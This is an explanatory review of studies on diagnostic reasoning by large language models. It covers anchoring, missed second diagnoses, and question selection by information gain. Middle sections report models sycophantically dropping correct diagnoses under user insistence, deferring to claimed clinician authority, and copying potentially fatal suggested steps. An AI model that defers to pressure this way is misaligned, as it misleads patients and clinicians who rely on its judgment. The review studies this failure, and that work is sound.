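For an earlier paper, *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue suggests the wrong answer. One describes a patient who has no brain but takes a blood thinner, which usually raises concern about bleeding in the brain. OpenAI's o1 responded to another, about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, with the claim that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead.

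Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions. The best models, all from 2024 or early 2025, were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days. The models often repeated the same wrong answer, so by this measure they were overconfident.

Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the low scores, since at least two of three physicians had to agree that a new medical graduate could reasonably answer each question. But the questions have no matched controls, so when a model gets the missing-brain question wrong, nobody can tell whether the blood thinner misled it or it would have failed anyway. Just over half of the questions also offered the option to seek more information, so a model that rarely picks it would score badly for a different reason. Kim and colleagues acknowledge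 that they haven't yet shown that the questions measure the Einstellung effect.

DeepSeek-R1 doesn't seem to find the same questions hard as the physicians did. On the 20 questions that most physicians got wrong, they averaged 36%, compared with 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on those 20, about the same as its overall score. Twenty questions is a small sample, but if people and models were both falling for the familiar cue, their mistakes would probably overlap more.

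### Changing which disease opens the case

Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, tested the effect of order in patients who have more than one condition. A doctor model interviews a simulated patient, played by another language model that answers from a fixed record. The doctor model can ask up to 20 questions before selecting all of its diagnoses from a list. Its prompt includes a warning that there may be several conditions and an instruction not to stop after finding one.

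For the order experiment, the researchers created 195 synthetic patients who each had two equally severe conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 interviewed every patient twice. One interview opened with a first symptom of one condition and two findings that belonged to it alone, and the other opened with the equivalent findings for the other condition. Each condition therefore came first once, so a difference between the condition that came first and the other one can't come from one disease being easier to recognise. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma-4, an open model from Google.

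| Result of the interview | GPT-5.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the condition that opened the interview | 65% | 58% |
| Found the other condition | 32% | 41% |
| Named both | 17% | 24% |
| Named only the opening condition | 47% | 33% |
| Named only the other condition | 15% | 17% |
| Named neither | 21% | 26% |

GPT-5.6 found the condition that the opening pointed to twice as often as the other condition. This is the best evidence that a recent model depends heavily on the information it is given first, though the patients were synthetic and the openings were unusually one-sided.

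GPT-5.6 could have shown this gap by asking the wrong questions, even if it weighed the early findings correctly. The opening included three findings that supported one condition, but the model had to ask for evidence of the other.

Kesmen and colleagues studied this with four open models, in interviews that opened with a single complaint. After each question, a fresh model run read the conversation so far and listed the diagnoses it supported. At the start, these lists included the opening condition 8 percentage points more often than an equally severe second one. When the questions ended, the gap was 16 points, with a wide uncertainty range of 2 to 29 points. The fresh run was not given the doctor model's suspected diagnoses, so the gap probably grew because of the questions, which had mostly collected evidence about the opening condition. In 46% of interviews, the second condition never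 appeared on the list before the questions ended, compared with 31% for the opening condition.

To measure the weighing alone, one would give the model the complete record twice, with the findings in a different order each time.

### Why a second diagnosis gets lost

The main CLIMB test used 1,600 cases with one to four conditions each, half built from DDXPlus and half from a decision guide for treating sick children. None of the six models named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews from either source. As the number of conditions per DDXPlus case rose from one to four, the share of conditions that the models found fell from 70% to 32%.

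Given the complete DDXPlus records of patients with two conditions, a simple statistical classifier identified the exact pair 91% of the time, compared with 23% for the best language model and 10% for GPT-5.6. The comparison isn't fair, because the classifier had trained on tens of thousands of cases from the same generator, but it shows that the records usually contained enough information to identify both conditions.

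One possible explanation is that the models treat diagnoses as mutually exclusive, as the simple form of Bayes' rule does. Suppose a patient with chest pain has both reflux and a pulmonary embolism. A model starts with probabilities of 0.90 for reflux and 0.10 for embolism, and is then given a finding that is 36 times as likely with embolism as without it. If only one diagnosis can be true, the odds of embolism go from 1:9 to 4:1, which makes embolism 0.80 and reflux 0.20. A model that names every condition above 0.50 then drops reflux, although the finding is not evidence against it. If the model estimated the probability of each condition separately, embolism would still rise to 0.80, but reflux would stay at 0.90 and the model would name both.

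The same assumption discourages a model from looking any further. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With 49 equally likely diagnoses, the uncertainty is log₂ 49, or about 5.6 bits. Once the model is 95% sure of one diagnosis and believes there can be only one, the uncertainty left is at most:

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.05 log₂ 48 ≈ 0.57 bits

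By the model's estimates, no question can be more useful than that on average, so asking about a second disease appears almost pointless, even though it may be the most useful question for a patient who has two diseases.

There is some evidence that diagnoses compete in this way. If a model considered each condition separately, adding a second disease shouldn't make the first harder to find, provided their findings don't overlap. In a set of respiratory cases, GPT-5.6 read the complete record and found a given condition 85.7% of the time when it was alone and 77.4% of the time when the patient also had another. A statistical classifier's rate also fell, from 96.4% to 92.9%, so overlapping findings explain part of GPT-5.6's drop. The rest could be due to chance. When both systems read a shorter set of answers chosen by a decision tree, GPT-5.6's rate fell by 8.9 points more than the classifier's,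 a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Kesmen and colleagues also changed the opening so that two of its three findings fitted both conditions. GPT-5.6 then named the second condition in 51% of interviews, up from 37%. It named both conditions in only 32%, up from 27%, and that rise may be due to chance. The researchers point out that a model could behave like this whether it treats diagnoses as exclusive or considers them separately. The first explanation remains plausible, but the data can't confirm it.

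Telling the models how many conditions to look for did little to solve the problem, and making GPT-5.6 keep asking questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

### Early diagnoses that don't recover

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested older models, Llama 2 and its relatives, on the records of 2,400 real patients with one of four causes of abdominal pain. They reported that the models were sensitive to the order of the information, although the same findings should lead to the same probabilities in any order. This sensitivity could come from anchoring on early findings or from giving too much weight to the latest one. The models often couldn't tell whether a blood result was above the normal range printed beside it, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

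Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models over a longer course of illness in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They wrote 20 difficult blood cancer cases and had 32 models work through each in three rounds, from the first clinic visit to the full genetic results. In each round, the model requested information one item at a time and then gave a diagnosis, which judge models marked as right, partly right or wrong.

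Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the last round. This may not reflect strong anchoring, because the standard rose between rounds. Naming the disease was enough in the first round, but by the last the model also had to give the genetic subtype and risk group. Of the 307 diagnoses that started out fully right, 156 (50.8%) later lost that rating. In one case, models correctly moved from myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, to acute myeloid leukaemia, but got only partial credit because they left out the full classification.

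Braitsch and colleagues therefore describe the models as anchored on a level of detail rather than on the wrong disease. Even that may be too strong. In the last round the models obtained only about a quarter of the available information, so many of them never had the genetic results and couldn't have given them too little weight.

The differences between models were large, although each figure comes from only a few cases. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its imperfect first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. The models that corrected their diagnoses most often also made fewer initial mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger models are more prone to anchoring.

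Anchoring was also hard to spot in the models' written reasoning, and anyone who relies on reading it to catch the problem is likely to miss most cases. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 1,008 pieces of this reasoning and found errors of any kind in only 89.

### What might cause anchoring

Lack of medical knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports that models failed four kinds of clinical inference task even when they had the relevant knowledge. In MedEinst, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 checked the twins, and a pair went into the test only if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis. All three still often missed that diagnosis when they had to make it themselves. This shows only that they could often recognise the right diagnosis, because agreeing with a suggested answer is easier than producing one.

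Kim and colleagues attribute anchoring on the typical picture to how often patterns appear in the training data. In medical text, a blood thinner followed by confusion usually leads to a bleed, so the model continues that pattern even when the patient doesn't fit it. This is a natural explanation, but neither they nor Chen and colleagues measured those frequencies. A direct test would count how often each disease appears with each finding in the training data and check whether models anchor most strongly on the most frequent combinations. The indirect evidence is mixed. Larger models generally did better on Kim's questions within the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families, whereas Chen and colleagues expect more capable models to follow learned patterns more strongly and do worse.

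Anchoring on early findings could also come from how earlier text shapes what a model writes next. Zeng and Zhang tested this more directly by planting earlier estimates, and they found the effect for a small model and a single risk estimate. In the CLIMB interviews, at least part of the problem came from the questions the models asked, so a better reading of the same conversation wouldn't fully fix it.

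Braitsch and colleagues suggest that long conversations make the problem worse, because models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text and do worse when a task is spread over many turns. Their cases could exceed 10,000 tokens by the final round. They didn't test this by giving a model the same information in one fresh prompt. But in the emergency cases of Mehandru and colleagues, most models did better when given the evidence step by step, so spreading it out isn't always harmful.

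The last possible cause is the stage of training that rewards a model for answers that graders prefer or that match an answer key. If a confident single diagnosis scores higher than "it could be either", the model may learn to settle on a diagnosis early and defend it. Jiang and colleagues raised a similar suspicion about training models to reason at length. The overconfidence that Kim and colleagues measured is consistent with this explanation, but a model could be overconfident for other reasons. A reasonable first test would be to run the same model on the altered cases before and after this stage, which none of these studies did.

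## How a diagnosis suggested by someone else sways model and clinician

In the anchoring tests, the misleading clue was part of the case, but it can also come from a person. A patient may decide that their chest pain is reflux before asking a chatbot, or a referring doctor may write "reflux" in the letter. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with its users whether or not they are right. A doctor who reads a model's list of diagnoses may also adopt the model's mistakes.

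### When an opinion counts as evidence

A suggested diagnosis can be evidence even without a new finding, as long as the person suggesting it is more likely to name a disease in patients who have it than in patients who don't.

After the new finding in the chest pain example, the probabilities were 0.37 for reflux, 0.21 for acute coronary syndrome and 0.42 for embolism. Suppose a doctor names the right condition 70% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 15% of the time. If this doctor suggests reflux, Bayes' rule raises the probability of reflux from 0.37 to 0.73. If the suggestion comes from a neighbour who blames reflux for every chest pain, it adds no information, and the probability should stay at 0.37.

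The doctor also adds nothing by repeating the opinion more firmly. If the doctor has read only the notes the model already has, the probability should stay well below 0.73.

A model that keeps both reflux and embolism on its list can favour one when a finding supports it. This is different from deferring to a user who sounds sure, because deferring doesn't involve weighing the candidates.

### Patients who have already made up their minds

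BiasMedQA, a 2024 benchmark, tested models on exam questions with added sentences meant to trigger common biases. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) turned 1,273 US medical licensing questions into conversations, with GPT-4o mini playing the patient.

The study tested six models in three conditions. In the first, the model only read the written question. In the second, it spent three rounds talking to a patient who described everything neutrally. In the third, the patient believed one of the question's wrong answers, stressed whatever fitted it and played down the rest. The model then chose from four options.

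| Model | Neutral patient | Patient with a wrong belief | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

Talking to the neutral patient changed accuracy by at most 6 points compared with reading the question, so the conversation alone doesn't explain the losses. With the biased patient, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing.

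The fall in accuracy is much better evidence of conformity than another result Zuo and colleagues cite, that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief. Each question has three wrong answers, so a model that erred at random would match the patient's belief in a third of its errors. The researchers also chose the most tempting wrong answer as the patient's belief, and models would probably pick that answer more often than the other two even without the patient's influence.

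That fall could mean that the model deferred to the patient or that it received a lopsided account of the symptoms. When the researchers passed the finished conversations to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the final answer, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most models. The conversations therefore contained much of the necessary information, but the original models had failed to use it. Warning the models about bias or making their word choice less random helped little and inconsistently. The two strongest models lost the least accuracy, and all six date from 2024 or earlier.

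### A doctor's word carries more weight

In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an opinion separately from that of the symptoms. They gave seven models the same findings in the same order for 1,035 cases and asked for a diagnosis. The user then named a wrong diagnosis, with no new findings, and attributed it either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. The models could decline to answer.

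Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' opinion than after the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 points. GPT-5-mini replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 116 cases after the clinicians' opinion and in 15 after the neighbours'. In 88% of those 116 cases, the new diagnosis was the one the clinicians had suggested. The gap was usually larger for the four models with medical training than for the three general-purpose ones, but the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of that training because they didn't have the same model from before and after it.

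Some of the gap came from other differences between the two prompts. GPT-5-mini's overall gap was about 14 points, calculated from the published figures. It fell to 7 when the researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only the description of who held the opinion.

It is sensible to trust doctors more than neighbours, but a test in which the doctors are always wrong makes any trust in them look like a mistake. Fang and colleagues therefore also described to the models panels of five clinicians who disagreed. All seven models became more accurate as the number of clinicians supporting the correct diagnosis rose from one to four. With the earlier conversation held fixed, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 90.0%.

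Naming a second candidate also helped. GPT-5-mini scored 59.4% when the user named only the wrong diagnosis, and 82.9% when the user named both the right and the wrong one without saying how many doctors backed each. Med42-8B, a small medical model, rose from 9.8% to 66.1%. Part of the gain comes from being given the answer, but the result also shows how much a lone wrong suggestion can lower accuracy by leaving the model with nothing to compare it with.

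The absolute scores are less certain than the comparisons. GPT-5-mini was also the judge model, and two resident physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it accepted.

Doctors are more likely to share a whole list than a single diagnosis. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. Each model first produced a differential from the case alone. It then received the case again with a differential and next steps suggested by a clinician, along with an instruction to do its own analysis.

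When the clinician's list lacked the true diagnosis, the models' lists included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was clear in 14 of the 21 configurations. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 1.7 to 4.4 for GPT-5 with more reasoning, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. An expert's list that contained the true diagnosis raised inclusion by 20.4 points, but a model could achieve that by copying the list.

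The models also copied dangerous advice. Clinicians had rated some of the suggested steps as potentially fatal. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of an expert's helpful suggestions.

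A simpler remedy was to add a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. When Lopez and colleagues did this, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended slightly above its unaided score. The models still benefited from the expert's list. Prompts helped much less in the study by Zuo and colleagues, but it used older models and simulated patients who never expressed doubt.

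### Giving up a correct answer

A user can dislodge a correct diagnosis without insisting on any one alternative. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with a method called stick-or-switch. The model first chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer. If it chooses correctly, the user offers another wrong answer, without giving a reason, and asks whether the model will stick or switch. This continues until the wrong answers run out.

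Even a small chance of switching adds up over repeated suggestions. If a model drops a correct diagnosis 5% of the time when someone suggests a different one, it will have lost 14% of its correct answers after three suggestions (1 − 0.95³).

On MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, the models averaged 57.4% when they saw all the options at once and 41.0% when they saw them one at a time. GPT-5.2's score barely changed, from 90.5% to 89.8%, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 73.6% to 56.3%. On harder cases from *JAMA* journals, GPT-4o's score fell from 69.2% to 52.5%.

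Three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, account for much of the average loss on MedQA, which is about 16 points with them and 8 without. All three ended at about 6%. After rejecting one answer, they accepted another from the user just under half the time, whether it was right or wrong. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to defer to users at exactly the same rate, so they were probably choosing at random, perhaps because of the answer format.

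Guo and colleagues also removed the right answer from the options, which made "none of the above" correct. They report that models switched away from this answer much more readily than from a correct diagnosis, with an average fall of 32 points on MedQA. However, the table of these results has the same starting scores as the table for correct diagnoses, for every model and dataset. The comparison therefore seems to use the wrong baseline, and the size of the fall is unreliable. The final scores still show a weakness, since GPT-5.2 kept "none of the above" through every wrong suggestion in only 69.5% of MedQA questions and 49.0% of the *JAMA* cases.

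In a shorter version, a model that had correctly answered "none of the above" received one more suggestion, either right or wrong. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of the right suggestions and 20.1% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 94.4% and 53.0% respectively. The three Qwen models and the very smallest models accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, a pattern that Guo and colleagues call "blind switching" and attribute to most models. The other models did distinguish between right and wrong suggestions, though often poorly.

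### Separating evidence from insistence

A model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on a test where every suggestion is wrong. Lopez and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the models with both right and wrong suggestions. A simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one from its list, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen correctly.

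| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | about 26% | about 6% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama agreed with nearly everything suggested to them, so a doctor can learn little from their agreement. With more reasoning, GPT-5 resisted wrong arguments but also rejected most of the right ones.

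The better GPT-5 setting depends on how often the person who disagrees with the model is right. If the clinician is right in half of the disagreements, the minimal setting is better because it gains more correct diagnoses than it loses. By these figures, the setting that changes its diagnosis less often becomes better once the clinician is wrong in more than about 60% of disagreements. A specialist and a worried patient might therefore need different settings.

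Lopez and colleagues also compared a bare assertion with an argument that cited facts from the case. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 16.5% of the time after the assertion and 45.7% after the argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, switching 73.9% of the time after the assertion and 42.9% after the argument. The researchers suggest that it may have treated an unexplained opinion as authoritative, though they did not test this. Nearly all the models accepted implausible diagnoses less often than plausible ones, but GPT-4o still accepted 78.5% of those that no expert would have listed.

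These arguments drew on facts the model already had. MED-STRESS, a benchmark that Fang and colleagues describe, adds valid corrective evidence when the model starts out wrong and applies sustained pressure when it starts out right. This comes closer to separating the effect of evidence from that of pressure, but the benchmark still tests the two on different cases.

A stricter test would stop one conversation after the model's first list, which might rank reflux first and embolism second, and continue it from there in several ways.

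| What the user adds | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A request to think again | Keep its ranking |
| Repeated insistence that it is embolism, with no reason | Keep its ranking |
| A finding eight times as likely with embolism as with reflux | Raise embolism |
| The same finding, with insistence that it is reflux | Still raise embolism |

The model is yielding to pressure if insistence changes its ranking more than the plain request does, and responding to evidence if the new finding changes the ranking more than the plain request does. The tester would need to include cases where the user's diagnosis is right and cases where it is wrong. The tester would also need to record probabilities as well as ranks, because a model's probabilities can shift far toward the user's diagnosis before the order changes.

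### Doctors who adopt the model's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician was given six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

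Physicians given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained errors in half of the cases. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). The score for overall diagnostic reasoning was 14.0 points lower in the group given flawed advice. Since only half of that group's cases came with flawed advice, the harm in those cases was probably about twice as large. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. No group worked without the model, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

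In practice a model gives both good and bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 exam-style questions, then saw a model's answer to each, with its sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

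When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 64% of the time. Physicians who were right gave up their answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong. Like models, doctors can resist a correct suggestion and be misled by a wrong one, but the tasks differ too much to compare these figures directly with the corresponding rates that Lopez and colleagues measured in models.

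These choices were strongly associated with how physicians judged the model's citations. Physicians kept their correct answer against wrong advice in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the model's sources supported that advice, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers didn't randomly assign the citations, and physicians who were already convinced by the model's answer may have read its sources more generously.

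Doctors and models can also make the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this by running the model in the background even when the doctor couldn't see its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the researchers randomly chose the consultations in which the doctor could see them.

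The doctors listed up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% when they couldn't. When the model was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. But because doctors often made the same error without seeing it, much of the apparent obedience in such studies may be coincidence. At least one author was affiliated with the tool's maker, and the unassisted doctors had no reference works.

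In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 cases with scans. One group worked without GPT-4. Of the other three, one saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, one saw a ranked list of five, and one saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

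Seeing GPT-4's reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone, while seeing the list raised it by only 2.5, which could be chance. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, 63% to 80% of answers from radiologists who saw the list matched that choice, compared with 25% to 31% for the single diagnosis and 30% for the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. If so, a differential would encourage premature closure, which it is meant to prevent.

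The evidence that the reasoning format has an advantage is weak. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, getting seven cases wrong with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with the reasoning. The mistakes in the list may simply have been more convincing. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a clear advantage.

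Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a sham AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, models' lists helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased output removed much of the benefit.

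### Who should give an opinion first

The order in which a doctor and a model give their opinions may matter if each can mislead the other. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, in which 70 US physicians completed 254 written cases using a customised version of GPT-4. The trial randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the model's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 wrote theirs first, gave it to the model and then revised it.

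The physicians who saw the model's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who wrote their own answers first averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 16. The physicians who wrote first had averaged 75% before they saw the model's analysis. The trial used those first answers as its baseline for physicians with ordinary resources, so part of the gain from 75% to 82% may have come from taking a second look.

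The order affected the model more visibly. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first and in 3% when the model went first. The model copied the physician's answers despite instructions to disregard them. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask for it before sharing a diagnosis, which Lopez and colleagues also recommend for models that agree too easily.

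The doctor and the model could each write a list from the case alone before comparing lists. That would protect both from being swayed by the other, but the trial did not include a group that worked this way.

It also doesn't show whether seeing the model's list first narrows a doctor's own thinking, because everyone had to name three diagnoses. Google's study can't show this either, because its internists wrote their own lists before they saw the model's. To measure this, a trial would have to let doctors list as many diagnoses as they liked and count the plausible ones that the model had not suggested.

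## Choosing the question or test that separates the candidates

Ranking pulmonary embolism second for a patient with chest pain does not help the patient if the model's next five questions are all about heartburn. Only a question that could reveal a finding that distinguishes the candidates is likely to change their order. In the interviews that Kesmen and colleagues studied, models mostly collected evidence about the condition they had encountered first, and its lead over the others grew.

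A simple check is to imagine each possible answer before asking. If none of them would change the ranking or the next step in care, the question isn't worth asking.

### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidates. For candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when one candidate has all the probability. With three candidates, it is highest, at about 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely.

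In the chest pain example from the first section, 19% of patients have the new finding, and Bayes' rule gives the probabilities after either result.

| | Reflux | Acute coronary syndrome | Embolism | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 bits |
| Finding present (19%) | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 1.53 bits |
| Finding absent (81%) | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.88 bits |

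The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards, with each answer weighted by its probability:

1.16 − (0.19 × 1.53 + 0.81 × 0.88) ≈ 0.16 bits

The average information gain can't be negative if the probabilities follow Bayes' rule, but a single answer can increase the entropy. If the finding is present, the clinician rightly becomes less certain, because the earlier lean towards reflux could have led to a misdiagnosis. A system that rewarded a model for growing more confident would penalize it for this answer, even though the answer shows that a dangerous disease needs to be considered.

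### Why cost and danger matter too

Entropy does not account for how dangerous each candidate is, so a question can score well by separating two harmless conditions. Suppose another patient has a 45% probability of reflux, 45% of a strained chest muscle and 10% of embolism. Pressing on the chest hurts every patient with a strain, no patient with reflux and half of those with embolism. This check gains 0.90 bits, while a scan that settles whether the patient has an embolism gains only 0.47.

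But the check doesn't help the clinician decide about embolism, because its probability stays at 10% whether or not pressing hurts. A test is useful for a decision only if a result could change what the clinician does. Suppose that treating an embolism brings 19 units of benefit and treating someone without one does 1 unit of harm, which gives the 5% treatment threshold from the first section. Treating this patient straight away has an expected value of 0.10 × 19 − 0.90 × 1, or 1 unit. With a perfect scan, the clinician would treat only patients who have an embolism, for an expected value of 1.9 units. The scan is therefore worth 0.9 units, minus any harm, delay and expense it causes.

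Asking about the finding in the first example yields only 0.16 bits, but the answer can change that decision. If the finding is absent, the probability of embolism falls from 10% to about 2.5%, below the threshold. By the same arithmetic, the question is worth about 0.4 units, and it may take ten seconds to ask. A clinician might reasonably ask several quick questions like this before ordering a scan, unless the patient is too ill to wait.

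### Relevant questions aren't always useful ones

*MediQ* (2024) was an early benchmark for this skill. One model plays a patient and another plays an expert, who starts with part of the case and decides at each turn whether to ask another question or answer. GPT-4 and Llama-3 struggled to gather the information they needed. The researchers built a version of the expert that was better at judging its own confidence, and it did better than those models.

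The benchmark's expert has separate modules for deciding whether to answer, writing the question and making the diagnosis. *ALFA* (2025) changed only the module that writes questions and ran the other two on the same small Llama model throughout, so a difference in accuracy reflects the questions rather than better medical knowledge. Most studies of question-asking lack this control.

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,387 exam and journal cases. The models either read a structured record or interviewed a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower in the interviews. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 67% to 32%.

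Between 90% and 99% of the models' questions were relevant to the case, but the models uncovered only 10% to 37% of the record. Uncovering more of the record didn't reliably improve accuracy. Kimi K2.5 uncovered 14% and had the best interview accuracy, at 42%, while the medical model HuatuoGPT uncovered 37% and had an accuracy of 36%. Accuracy usually levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. Relevance is a poor measure of how well a model asks questions, because a question can be relevant to chest pain and still get the same answer from every patient who has it.

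### Evidence chosen in advance and in hindsight

In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ziyang Ling measured how much worse a model does at diagnosis when it has to choose its own evidence. The model correctly diagnosed 190 of 320 cases when it could read everything. Ling removed nine of those 190 for technical reasons, leaving 181 cases that the model was known to be able to solve.

Each case had an opening complaint and a set of separate facts. In the foresight condition, the model requested one piece of information at a time in its own words, and a matching program released at most one fact per request. In the hindsight condition, the same model read all the facts, but not the reference diagnosis, and ranked the six it found most useful. After each step, a fresh run of the model made a diagnosis from the complaint and the facts released so far.

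| Requests made or facts supplied | Correct with its own requests | Correct with facts picked in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| 12 (140 of the cases) | 47.9% | 77.1% |

The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these results. According to the main text, the strict study used GPT-5.5. According to the appendix, DeepSeek V3.2 generated the questions, ranked the facts and made the diagnoses, while GPT-5.5 graded them (one line lists GPT-5.4 as the grader instead). The figures are probably DeepSeek's, because the appendix is much more detailed.

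Part of the loss comes from requests that produced no new fact. Of 1,086 requests, 58.7% produced a new fact, 25.3% returned one the model already had and 16.0% matched nothing. The first request produced a new fact 91% of the time, and the sixth did so 41% of the time. Three requests therefore yielded an average of 2.09 facts, compared with three in the hindsight condition.

Ling also cut each hindsight list to the number of facts the model had obtained. Hindsight accuracy fell to 63.0%, so having too few facts accounts for about 10 of the 40 points, and which facts the model had accounts for the other 30. In 64.6% of cases, six requests did not produce the fact that the model later ranked as most useful.

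One patient was a 22-year-old man with a painful, swollen ring finger. The model had information that the swelling was getting worse and the last joint was tender, and it diagnosed an infection. In hindsight, it ranked two other facts first, which together point to a torn tendon: the finger had caught on another player's jersey, and the man couldn't bend its tip. Asking how the pain began, or having him try to bend the fingertip, would have separated the two diagnoses.

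The matching program also caused some of the problems. When the model requested a blood count and inflammatory markers in this case, the program returned a blood pressure reading and counted it as a new fact. The program matches words, so a sensible question can fail because of its phrasing.

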